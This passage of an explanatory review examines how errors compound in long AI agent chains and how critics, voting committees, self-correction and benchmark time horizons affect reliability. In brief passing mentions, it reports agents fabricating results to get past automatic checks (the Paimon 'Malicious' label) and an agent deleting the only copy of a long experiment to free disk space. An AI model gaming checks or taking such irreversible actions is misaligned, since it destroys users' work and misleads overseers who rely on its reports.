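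The researchers also followed claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, and deleted 11.4%, while 21.3% remained as unsupported as before and 7.3% became worse. In 3.8% of cases, it spoiled or removed a claim that had been true. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, while the hallucination score improved. An agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less. Looking only for unsupported claims would encourage this, so a critic also needs to check whether anything important is missing.

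### What a critic does to the error rate

Suppose a critic checks the result of every step. If the critic rejects a result, the program discards it and redoes the step from scratch until the critic accepts. The critic's detection rate, d, is the share of wrong results it rejects, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct results it rejects.

A result is wrong and gets through with probability e(1 - d). It is right and gets through with probability (1 - e)(1 - f). Rejected results drop out of the calculation, because the step starts again with the same chances as before. The error rate among accepted steps is therefore:

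error rate after checking = e(1 - d) / (e(1 - d) + (1 - e)(1 - f))

Suppose each step in a 50-step chain has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a critic rejects 80% of wrong results and 10% of right ones. Then 1% of all results are wrong but accepted and 85.5% are right and accepted, so the error rate among accepted results is 0.01/0.865, or about 1.2%. If the chain reruns each rejected step until the critic accepts a result, the chance that all 50 steps are right rises from 0.08 to about 0.56.

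| Detection rate (d) | False-alarm rate (f) | Error rate per accepted step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 5% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.8% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 86% |

Missed errors do far more damage than false alarms. A critic that rejects 40% of correct results still raises the chain's success rate fivefold, although it causes many more reruns. False alarms are common even with a good critic, because most results are correct. A critic that catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8) and rejects 10% of correct results (f = 0.1) rejects 13.5% of all results, and about 70% of those rejected are correct.

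The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before checking, the odds that a result is right are 19 to 1, and the critic multiplies them by (1 - f)/(1 - d), which is 4.5 here. The critic improves the odds only if d is greater than f, meaning that it rejects wrong results more often than right ones. Two independent critics who must both approve would multiply the odds by about 20 (4.5 × 4.5), and the chain would succeed 88% of the time.

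Voting is better than a critic on easy steps, where each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a right answer by 19, but it backfires on steps that the agents usually get wrong. The factor by which a critic multiplies the odds depends only on the critic. On a confusing step where the agent is right only 40% of the time, the same critic would raise the chance of a right answer to 75%. If one of the 50 steps is like this, a chain with a critic succeeds about 42% of the time, compared with 23% for voting with a lead of three. This is the best theoretical argument for critics, but it holds only if the critic judges confusing steps as well as easy ones.

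#### When the same error keeps coming back

The formula assumes that every retry is independent, both in the agent's chance of making an error and in the critic's chance of missing it. Real retries may repeat the same mistake. For example, the 5% error rate might come entirely from steps that the agent always gets wrong. Even if the critic catches each wrong attempt 80% of the time, the program retries until the critic accepts, so the critic eventually misses the error. The critic then adds delay but leaves the final error rate at 5%.

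A retry limit prevents this if the program stops and requests help at the limit. With three attempts, the critic would reject the repeated error all three times in 51% of cases, but it would reject three right results in a row in only 0.1% of cases. Developers of working systems usually set a limit, and many also send the critic's comments back to the agent so that the next attempt is drawn from a different distribution.

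### A team with vetoes

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a financial analysis system that their company, Isotopes AI, built with more than 50 specialised agents. They compare it to an office where nobody can approve their own work.

A planner writes a plan and lists the criteria the results must meet. The user must approve the plan before work starts. Other agents then write code to query databases or process files, and a separate program runs it, so that the models receive summaries instead of the raw data. A critic compares the result with the criteria. If it rejects the result, the same team tries again under the same plan, and the planner receives only the version that passes. If the team keeps failing, the system returns to the user for a new plan.

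Separate critics check the plans, code, charts and final output, and any one of them can stop the work. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues prefer this to a majority vote, which could overrule the only agent that recognizes a problem. They also run writers and critics on models from different companies, hoping that the models will miss different errors. Writers start on cheap, fast models, and the system switches to stronger ones if a critic rejects their work.

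In one task, the system had to match nine invoices from three suppliers against a company's recorded expenses. The code critic flagged that the extracted data for one supplier had no invoice numbers, and the team needed four attempts to fix this. Dates were missing for another supplier and totals for the third. The later steps would have run on these blank fields without an error message. The system matched eight invoices and correctly reported that payment for the ninth was still pending.

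#### What the catch rates measure

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues analysed 522 sessions with real users. In 130, the work passed every critic the first time. Of the other 392, the code critic rescued 337 and the chart critic 7, a combined rate of 87.8%. The output critic rescued 7 of the remaining 48, or 14.6%. Users rejected the results of the other 41 sessions, 7.9% of the total.

The 87.8% counts sessions that ended in approval after at least one rejection, so it isn't the detection rate d in the formula. Some of the rejected work may have been right, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms. Their "base error rate" of 75% counts every session in which a critic stepped in, so it could be much too high. Some errors may also have got past both the critics and the users. The code critic's figure includes syntax errors and misuse of other software,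 many of which would show up as soon as the code ran.

They also multiply the share of sessions needing help by the share that escaped each layer of critics, and note that the result matches the observed 7.9%. All three shares come from the same counts, so the match is almost inevitable and is not evidence that the layers fail independently.

A small comparison gives more direct support. On a version of the invoice task with a known discrepancy of $40, a single agent found the right answer in 6 of 10 trials, and the team found it in 18 of 20. When asked to verify five of its correct answers, the single agent changed three to wrong ones. With so few trials on one task, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

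### A committee that reviews the work before it runs

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a committee of critics much more carefully in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*. Their system, Paimon, simulates how atoms move in a material. A coordinating agent divides the job into subtasks and gives each to an agent that specialises in one scientific program.

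Paimon's critics are mainly meant to catch what Park and colleagues call silent errors, where a simulation finishes normally and gives a plausible but physically wrong result. Loud errors, such as crashes, are at least visible to the agent. Benign errors make little difference to the result.

Two copies of GPT-5 read everything the specialist agent has done on the subtask, including its instructions, the tools it used and their output. Each then votes for one of four labels:

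- Pass means that the agent followed the instructions and the critic found no errors.
- Concern means that there may be a problem, for example because the agent didn't inspect its output files.
- Reject means that there is a definite error.
- Malicious means that the agent knows it has failed and is making up results to get past the automatic checks.

One Malicious vote fails the subtask. One Reject vote sends it back for revision, and so do Concern votes from more than half the critics, which means both critics if there are only two. Otherwise, the work passes.

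When the committee asks for a revision, a smaller model summarises the critics' objections and the agent tries to address them. If the committee is still asking for changes after two turns, the subtask fails. By default, the program then clears the agent's memory and gives it one more attempt before reporting the failure to the coordinator. For LAMMPS, a widely used program that simulates the motion of atoms, the committee reviews the script before the simulation runs, so it can catch mistakes before they use hours of computing time. It reviews the other agents' work when they try to finish a subtask.

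Since one Reject is enough, the committee works like the pair of critics that must both approve. Two independent critics that each catch 80% of errors (d = 0.8) and wrongly stop 10% of good work (f = 0.1) would together catch 96% of errors and wrongly stop 19% of good work. Two copies of the same model are probably far from independent.

#### How much the committee helped

Park and colleagues collected 100 LAMMPS scripts for each of several tasks and versions of the system. A language model graded the scripts against a checklist, and it agreed with human experts on all 50 scripts they examined. The version without critics already had a helper model that marked the relevant parts of the software's documentation. Adding the committee of critics to this version raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95% on a thermal conductivity task, and from 19% to 34% on a harder task, depositing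 copper on a surface.

The agent's typical mistake in the thermal task was to leave out one option when calculating heat flow. The script ran without an error message, but the result was wrong. The critics compared the script with the documentation and pointed out the missing option, and the agent added it.

These figures describe scripts that the committee had accepted, so they can be compared with the formula. The odds of a correct script rose about sevenfold on the thermal task but only about twofold on the copper task. The committee therefore helped less on the harder task, which weakens the theoretical argument for using critics on difficult steps. One reason may be that the rules for the copper task were spread across two documents. Some of the gains may also have come from using more capable models as critics, since the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the scripts.

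Park and colleagues then tested a complete five-stage workflow in which Paimon had to work out how fast lithium ions move through a battery liquid. They supplied precomputed simulation results after each correct stage so that they could run the workflow hundreds of times. The critics had their clearest effect at the last stage, where a user would have had little reason to doubt a wrong answer within a factor of two of the right one. Among the runs that reached that stage, the share reporting such an answer fell from 17.8% to 7.5% with critics.

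Park and colleagues also ran the full simulations 30 times. Paimon made silent errors in four runs, and a single GPT-5 agent with the same tools and instructions made them in 12. Critics weren't the only difference between the two systems, and Park and colleagues warn that a better single agent might do better. They found that the success rate fell with every stage of the workflow, even with critics, and they expect a longer workflow to be less reliable than a short one.

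### Checks that overlap

So far, each critic has judged one piece of work at a time. If several checks overlap, one result can help interpret another. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* presents a theory of such networks and illustrates it with agents checking a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third step wrongly rewrites 2k + 2j as 2(k + j + 1).

Four agents each examine one step. The first two report that their steps are right, and the other two can't decide. Three more agents test groups of steps. The test of steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 must be right. The test of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails. Since steps 1 and 2 are right, the mistake must be in step 3. The remaining test, of steps 2, 3 and 4, runs out of time, but the team has found the mistake without it.

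When one test covers a group of steps, a pass shows that every step is right, but a failure identifies the wrong step only if all the others are already known to be right.

#### When repeated checks settle everything

The theory uses density evolution, a method from the study of error-correcting codes that tracks the share of unresolved claims from one round of messages to the next. The simplest case uses parity checks, which show whether the number of true claims in a group is odd or even. If an agent knows whether each claim in the group but one is true, it can use the parity check to work out the last one.

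Suppose that each claim belongs to three checks and each check covers six claims. Let a be the share of claims on which the agents abstain at the start, and x the chance that a message from a claim to a check still says "unknown". A check can settle a claim if it knows the other five, which has probability (1 - x)^5. When a claim sends a message to one check, it uses what it has learned from the other two, so that no check simply gets its own evidence back. The message remains unknown if the agent abstained and neither of those two checks could settle the claim:

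next x = a × (1 - (1 - x)^5)²

If the agents abstain on 40% of claims, x falls from 0.40 to 0.34, then to 0.31, and eventually to zero. If they abstain on 45%, x stops falling at about 0.36, and about 32% of the claims stay unresolved however long the agents continue. The threshold between these outcomes is about 43%, so a slightly better agent can let the network resolve every claim instead of leaving about a third undecided.

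This calculation assumes a very large network in which every check works. In practice, some checks time out and some messages get lost, so some errors will remain no matter how many rounds are run. For example, if agents abstain on one claim in ten and one check in ten times out, about one claim in 10,000 will have neither an opinion from its own agent nor a working check.

#### Patterns that block recovery

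The proof example can fail in three ways. If both tests that include step 3 time out, nobody can find the mistake. If the agent checking step 2 also abstains, the failed test of steps 1, 2 and 3 leaves two steps that could contain the mistake. And if a test identifies step 3 but its message arrives in a format the receiving agent can't read, the result is lost.

A stopping set is a group of claims that remains unresolved after all possible messages. More rounds don't help, because every remaining check either has no verdict or covers too many unknowns. Developers can remove small stopping sets by adding tests that separate their members, such as a test of step 2 without step 3. In large networks with many short loops, agents can also receive the same evidence by different routes and mistake it for independent support.

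All of this assumes that an agent or check may abstain but never certifies something false. Each round can then only help, because it can add known claims but never has to revise earlier ones. A proof checker such as Lean comes close to this. A language-model critic with a detection rate of 0.8 doesn't, because it approves one in five wrong results.

One false approval can lead the team to blame a correct step by the same reasoning. Suppose the agent checking step 3 wrongly approves it and the agent checking step 2 abstains. The test of steps 1, 2 and 3 still fails. Since steps 1 and 3 count as right, the team concludes that the mistake is in step 2.

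## The case that one capable agent can correct itself

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that any language model's output will go wrong if it is long enough. If he is right, a single agent is unreliable over a long chain of steps unless something else catches its errors.

LeCun applies the formula for error compounding to tokens instead of steps. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far, and it can't take a token back. For most questions, the correct answers are a tiny share of all the texts the model could write. Suppose that each token has a probability e of leading out of that small set, and that no later token can lead back in. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability (1-e)^n, which falls toward zero as the answer gets longer, even if e is small. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*,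 calculates that this probability halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%. A report of 5,000 tokens would need an error rate of about one in 7,000 to have an even chance of being right.

The way models learn could make errors compound faster than the formula implies. During training, a model mostly predicts the next word of texts that people wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including any errors. An error can take it into a situation for which the training texts contain few examples, so a second error may be more likely than the first.

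Current models write coherent text many pages long, so at least one assumption in LeCun's argument must be wrong, though his critics disagree about which one.

### Errors in a few key tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that every token carries the same risk. In the sentence "the firm sold 40,800 units last year", a wrong figure can ruin an investment note, but the other words follow largely from grammar and context. They call the risky ones key tokens, and give them their own error rate:

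success ≈ (1 - e_key)^k × (1 - e_non)^(n-k)

Here k is the number of key tokens among the n tokens of the answer, and e_non is the much smaller error rate of the rest. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If every token in a 1,000-token answer had a 1% error rate, the answer would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. If only 90 of the tokens carried that risk, the answer would be right 40% of the time.

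This is a big improvement, but the decline is still exponential. An answer ten times as long would have 900 key tokens and would be right about 0.01% of the time. The decline is slower than exponential only if k grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that k may grow with the logarithm or the square root of n, or stop growing, because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of critical decisions. If k stopped growing, the success rate would stop falling once the model had made those decisions.

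Their evidence for this is indirect. For example, they cite a system that compressed its context by 99% and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy. That result bears on how much earlier text a model needs to read, not on how many decisions it has to get right. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

Even if they are right about tokens, their reply barely changes the expected success rate of the 50-step chain, because each step depends on earlier ones and so contains at least one key decision. With a 5% error rate per step, the chain still succeeds only 8% of the time.

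### A chain that can get back on track

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumption that errors are permanent. A model working with a verifier, such as Lean's checker, can back up and try again when the verifier rejects a step. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a chain that can recover, to see which better fits the success rates of real systems at different chain lengths. The post reports no results from this test.

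The rival model adds one number to the two-state chain behind p^n. A chain that is on track, meaning that its current state is right, still goes off track with probability e at each step, but one that is off track now returns with probability r, the recovery rate. If a is the probability that the chain is on track now, then:

next a = a × (1 - e) + (1 - a) × r

In the long run, a settles at the value where the chain leaves the track as often as it returns, so that a × e = (1 - a) × r. This gives:

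long-run share on track = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.05 and r = 0.2, the share is 0.80. A stretch on track lasts 20 steps on average and a stretch off track lasts five, so the chain is on track for 20 of every 25 steps. Raising r to 0.6 increases the share to 0.92.

A chain that starts on track approaches this value quickly:

share on track after n steps = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 - e - r)^n

If r is zero, this reduces to (1-e)^n, which is LeCun's formula. The table uses e = 0.05 throughout.

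| Recovery rate (r) | On track after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 92% | 92% |

If an agent notices and fixes its mistakes at a reasonable rate, a chain of 500 steps is no riskier than one of 50, because the agent has usually repaired all but its most recent errors. This is the main theoretical argument for using a single agent. The agent needs only a moderate ability to correct itself, and it has a chance to do so at every step if it can reread its whole history.

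Two of the model's assumptions favor the agent. First, it treats a repair as one step, but an agent that discovers at step 40 that it misread the heat-pump maker's sales at step 1 has to redo the growth rate, the forecast and everything else based on that figure. Second, it keeps r constant, although old errors are probably harder to find than new ones, as they were in Singh and Pawar's pipeline.

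### Ending right and never going wrong

Recovery raises the chance that a chain ends in a correct state, but the chance that all 50 steps are free of error stays at 8% whatever the value of r. With r = 0.2, a 50-step chain goes off track about twice on average and usually comes back.

A computer program, a proof or an investment note normally only needs to be correct at the end, as long as nobody acts on an early draft. Such tasks also allow time for a final review. If the agent spent ten more steps only looking for errors, with r = 0.2 and no new mistakes, the chance of a wrong result would fall from 20% to about 2%. But review can introduce new mistakes. In the invoice test, researchers asked the single agent to verify five right answers, and it made three of them wrong.

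Other tasks allow no mistakes along the way, because an agent can't recall a payment or restore a deleted file that had no other copy. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. This deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and lost weeks of computation. The benchmark still scored the run as a success because the project worked at the end. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across the runs they studied, and 75% of them were irreversible. Steps like these need a check before the agent acts, however good it is at fixing mistakes later.

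### How often agents recover in practice

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs by agents built on several model families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The runs came from standard tests of software engineering, computer use (in a terminal) and data analysis in biology. Human annotators located the first mistake in each run. For software and computer use, the data also include a label for every step.

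The labels seem to provide both numbers needed for the two-state chain. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. If a right step after a wrong one counted as a recovery, r would be about 0.60 in software engineering and 0.42 in computer use, and agents would be on track 95% and 89% of the time.

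But a correct step can leave an earlier mistake in place, as the division in the heat-pump note did. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two domains, the last step looked right on its own. Rahman and colleagues therefore count a run as recovered only if it solves the task. By this standard, agents recovered from their first mistake in 30.5% of runs.

The recovery rate was 72% in software engineering but only 19% in computer use. The software agents were worse at noticing their mistakes in their own reasoning, overlooking them in 76% of cases. They recovered more often because failing tests and error messages revealed problems, and passing tests confirmed the repairs. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

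A rough calculation applies these rates to the 50-step chain. The runs in the two domains averaged about 30 steps. If the first mistake typically comes halfway through, a 72% chance of recovering in the remaining 15 steps corresponds to r = 0.08, and a 19% chance to r = 0.014. With e = 0.05, a 50-step chain would end on track about 62% of the time at the higher rate and 25% at the lower. Both are far better than the 8% expected without recovery, so LeCun's assumption of no recovery is too pessimistic. But the higher figure depends on tests that many tasks don't have, such as writing an investment note that recommends a factory.

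### Models that read their own mistakes

The two-state chain also assumes that e stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure would have to come from its length. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between -99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total.

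They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant error rate of 1% would have about an even chance of completing 69. Larger models completed more turns, but accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the error rate e was rising.

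The models' main difficulty was keeping track of the total. They stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. They slowly got worse at adding a given number to their own running total, and did worse still when they also had to look up the number.

Accuracy may have fallen because a longer context is harder to use, whatever it contains, or because the model was reacting to the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling the share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored step accuracy, so an inherited mistake did not by itself lower the model's score.

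Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Larger models did better, and the largest, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models had this problem too. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to produce likely continuations of their context, because a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

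They also looked for the effect in realistic tasks, using failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) had a cause resembling this effect. These figures depend on how the annotations are interpreted, so they are much weaker evidence than the controlled test.

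#### Thinking before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, had taught these models to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The training may have shifted the models away from continuing the text and toward getting the task right. The program also removes each turn's reasoning from the history, so the model reasons about the next turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

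Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop them from making more errors when the history contained errors. The researchers had to write artificial reasoning for the earlier steps, however, and they warn that this complicates the result.

This result supports the case for a single agent, but it concerns e and not r. The experiment shows that past mistakes needn't cause new ones, but it doesn't show that the model goes back and repairs them. A thinking model that adds the right number to a wrong total gets full marks for that turn and still ends with the wrong answer.

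#### Shorter histories and self-checks

Models run without thinking did better when they saw fewer of their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns, and it completed more turns before failing as they shortened this window. The model needed only the current state for this task, as in MAKER's puzzle, but that is rarely enough for real work.

Instructions to self-check worked less well. At each turn, the researchers told the model to verify its previous total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. In this task, verifying the total means redoing the whole chain so far, so the check is longer and more error-prone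 than the step being checked.

#### The longest runs in 2025

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six without reasoning. If every addition is equally likely to go wrong, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900.

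At GPT-5's per-step error rate, a 50-step chain would succeed 99.5% of the time without critics or votes. This holds only for steps as simple as adding two-digit numbers from a list, but on such steps a good model already needed little checking in 2025.

### Why voting helped so little

Sinha and colleagues took a vote at every turn, as MAKER does, but voting gave them only a marginal improvement. This seems to contradict MAKER's million correct moves, and the known inefficiency of voting on complete runs doesn't explain the difference.

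The voters were samples from Gemma3 12B without thinking. The researchers took enough samples to match the number of tokens the same model used when it reasoned step by step. With two words per turn, the vote was far less accurate than step-by-step reasoning, and also less accurate than a larger model without reasoning. With one word per turn, voting helped only slightly. The researchers conclude that parallel samples can't match the advantage of longer reasoning for long execution.

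The result with two words per turn fits the theory of voting, in which extra votes can't help when the right answer isn't the most common one. The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models could hardly do two additions in one turn without reasoning, so the right total was probably not their most common answer. MAKER's agents, by contrast, could write out some reasoning before each move and were almost always right.

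With one word per turn, the model was almost perfect at the start, so the small gain needs another explanation. Most likely, the voters' errors were not independent because all the voters read the same history. If that history contained mistakes, self-conditioning would make every sample more likely to be wrong at the same turn. MAKER's voters saw only the current position and the previous move, so they had no history of mistakes to imitate.

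Neither experiment tests this directly. Sinha and colleagues didn't combine voting with a shortened history, and Meyerson and colleagues didn't try voters that read the full history. The two results are compatible if voting works only on steps that the model usually gets right and with contexts that don't mislead all the voters. They also give a good reason to use a single agent when a step is hard without reasoning, since a developer may do better to let one agent think for longer than to collect quick answers from many.

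### How long single agents work in 2026

Newer evidence comes mainly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. They attributed the growth of horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, as we would expect if one capable agent can correct itself.

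By early 2026 the horizon had grown to many hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

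In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer tasks. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continue to improve exponentially on some tasks but remain weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

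Other tests on workplace tasks show a similar weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. This matches the contrast Rahman and colleagues found between software and computer use. Single agents work longest where the environment gives them feedback on their mistakes.

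*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 77 long terminal tasks. Many runs kept improving for a long time, and partial-progress scores often rose steadily even in runs that never passed. This is hard to explain if the first error ruins the whole chain. However, a large share of the total cost went on the final hour of runs that never solved the task.

Smaller models still struggle to keep track of state. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had models write down a counter and read it back at every step while extra text appeared in the context. The extra text impaired their tracking of the counter far more than their work within each step. *LEAD* (2026) argues from algorithmic puzzles that long execution can't be stable unless the task is divided into parts, a conclusion closer to MAKER's.

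### Whether the risk rises as a task goes on

A long horizon doesn't show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord first proposed the simplest answer, that the risk is the same for every minute of human work. This is the formula p^n with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

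Ord withdrew this proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk per minute change. The risk is constant if the curve's shape parameter, k (unrelated to votes or key tokens), is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. A falling risk would help the single agent, since the longer a run had gone well, the less likely it would be to fail in the next minute.

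However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves can't show this, because they compare different tasks, some of which are harder for the agent than others. Suppose that 50% of the surviving runs fail every hour on half of all tasks, and only 1% fail every hour on the other half. The risk is constant within each task. But the average success rate falls by about 25% over the first hour of task length and by only 4% between four and five hours, because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

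Zhao avoids the problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If the risk is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry as much risk as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task. If the risk rises as the agent works, the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first, so the two short attempts are safer. Comparing the chance that both short attempts succeed with the chance that the long one does can therefore show whether the risk rises or falls.

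No model in METR's data showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In the older of the two datasets, all five frontier models showed a rising risk. The newer dataset is less clear. Three of the five models that Zhao could test most reliably showed a rising risk, but the result disappeared for all ten frontier models when the analysis used only tasks that humans had completed while being timed. Zhao also has to assume that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length, which the data can't confirm.

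A rising risk might mean that errors build up, as LeCun would expect, or that human time is a poor measure of difficulty, so that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give some evidence for the second explanation in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length above that. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths.

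METR also reports that, on repeated attempts at tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came only from random slips with the same risk at each step, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. Many of GPT-5's failures must therefore come from particular tasks that it can't do. A majority vote among its complete attempts could change the result only on the third with mixed results.

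## Whether the checkers make the same mistakes

An agent with a 5% error rate might have a 5% chance of making a mistake on every step. Or it might get 95% of steps right every time and the other 5% wrong every time, because it has misunderstood something or lacks a fact it needs. Without voting, either agent would complete about 8% of 50-step chains. Voting would raise the first agent's completion rate to 99.3% but leave the second agent's at 8%, because the second agent's votes would all go to the same wrong answers.

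In the heat-pump example, if one voter misreads 40,800 as 48,000, two other voters will probably outvote it. But if a large table in the annual report gives 48,000 as the number of pumps built, every voter might mistake it for the number sold, and the program would then pass on the wrong figure with unanimous support.

### The ceiling on the 50-step chain

Most agents presumably make both shared and independent errors. Suppose that each voter is wrong on 5% of steps, and that one in five of these errors is shared by every voter while the rest are independent. All the voters then give the same wrong answer on 1% of steps. Voting can't get more than 99% of steps right, however many voters there are, so a 50-step chain's chance of success can't exceed 0.99^50, or about 0.60.

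| Share of errors that every voter makes | Success with a lead of three | Success with unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | approaches 100% |
| One in ten | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| One in five | 60.3% | 60.5% |
| Half | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| All | 7.7% | 7.7% |

A lead of three votes already brings the chain's chance of success almost to its maximum, so more votes would mostly add cost. For the chain to have a 95% chance of success, the checkers could share no more than about one error in 50.

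Critics have the same problem. In an example from *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a 10% blind spot shared by all the verifiers caps reliability at 0.91, however many of them check the work. Adding a critic can even do harm. Suppose the critic that catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of right results is joined by a second critic that misses the same errors. The second catches nothing new but rejects another tenth of the right results. Errors then make up a larger share of the accepted results, and the 50-step chain's chance of success falls from 56% to 52%. Two independent critics would have raised it to 88%.

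### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers measure error correlation by recording a 1 for each question a voter gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right, then calculating the correlation between two voters' records. The result, called φ (phi), is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both voters are wrong on exactly the same questions. For a panel, they average φ over all pairs of voters.

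The average of k independent votes has a variance of one vote's variance divided by k. (Here k is the number of voters, not the lead.) If the votes are correlated, each one partly repeats the other k - 1, and the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k-1)φ. The panel's average is therefore only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent voters:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k-1)φ)

Nine voters with φ = 0.44 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two independent votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, or about 2.3 here, so even a thousand such voters would be worth less than three independent ones. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where people sampled from the same place often give similar answers.

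A panel's number of effective votes doesn't determine how often its majority is right. Aksu derives the same formula and presents it as a measure of how tightly the share of votes clusters around its average. In the chain where one error in five is shared, φ is about 0.19, and the limit is 5.2 effective votes. Five independent voters would complete that chain correctly 94% of the time, but its actual ceiling is 60.5%. That ceiling follows from another of Aksu's theorems, which shows that as a panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In this chain, that share is 1% of steps. A low number of effective votes is a warning, but a developer would need to know how the errors are spread across steps to predict the result.

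### Nine judges from seven companies

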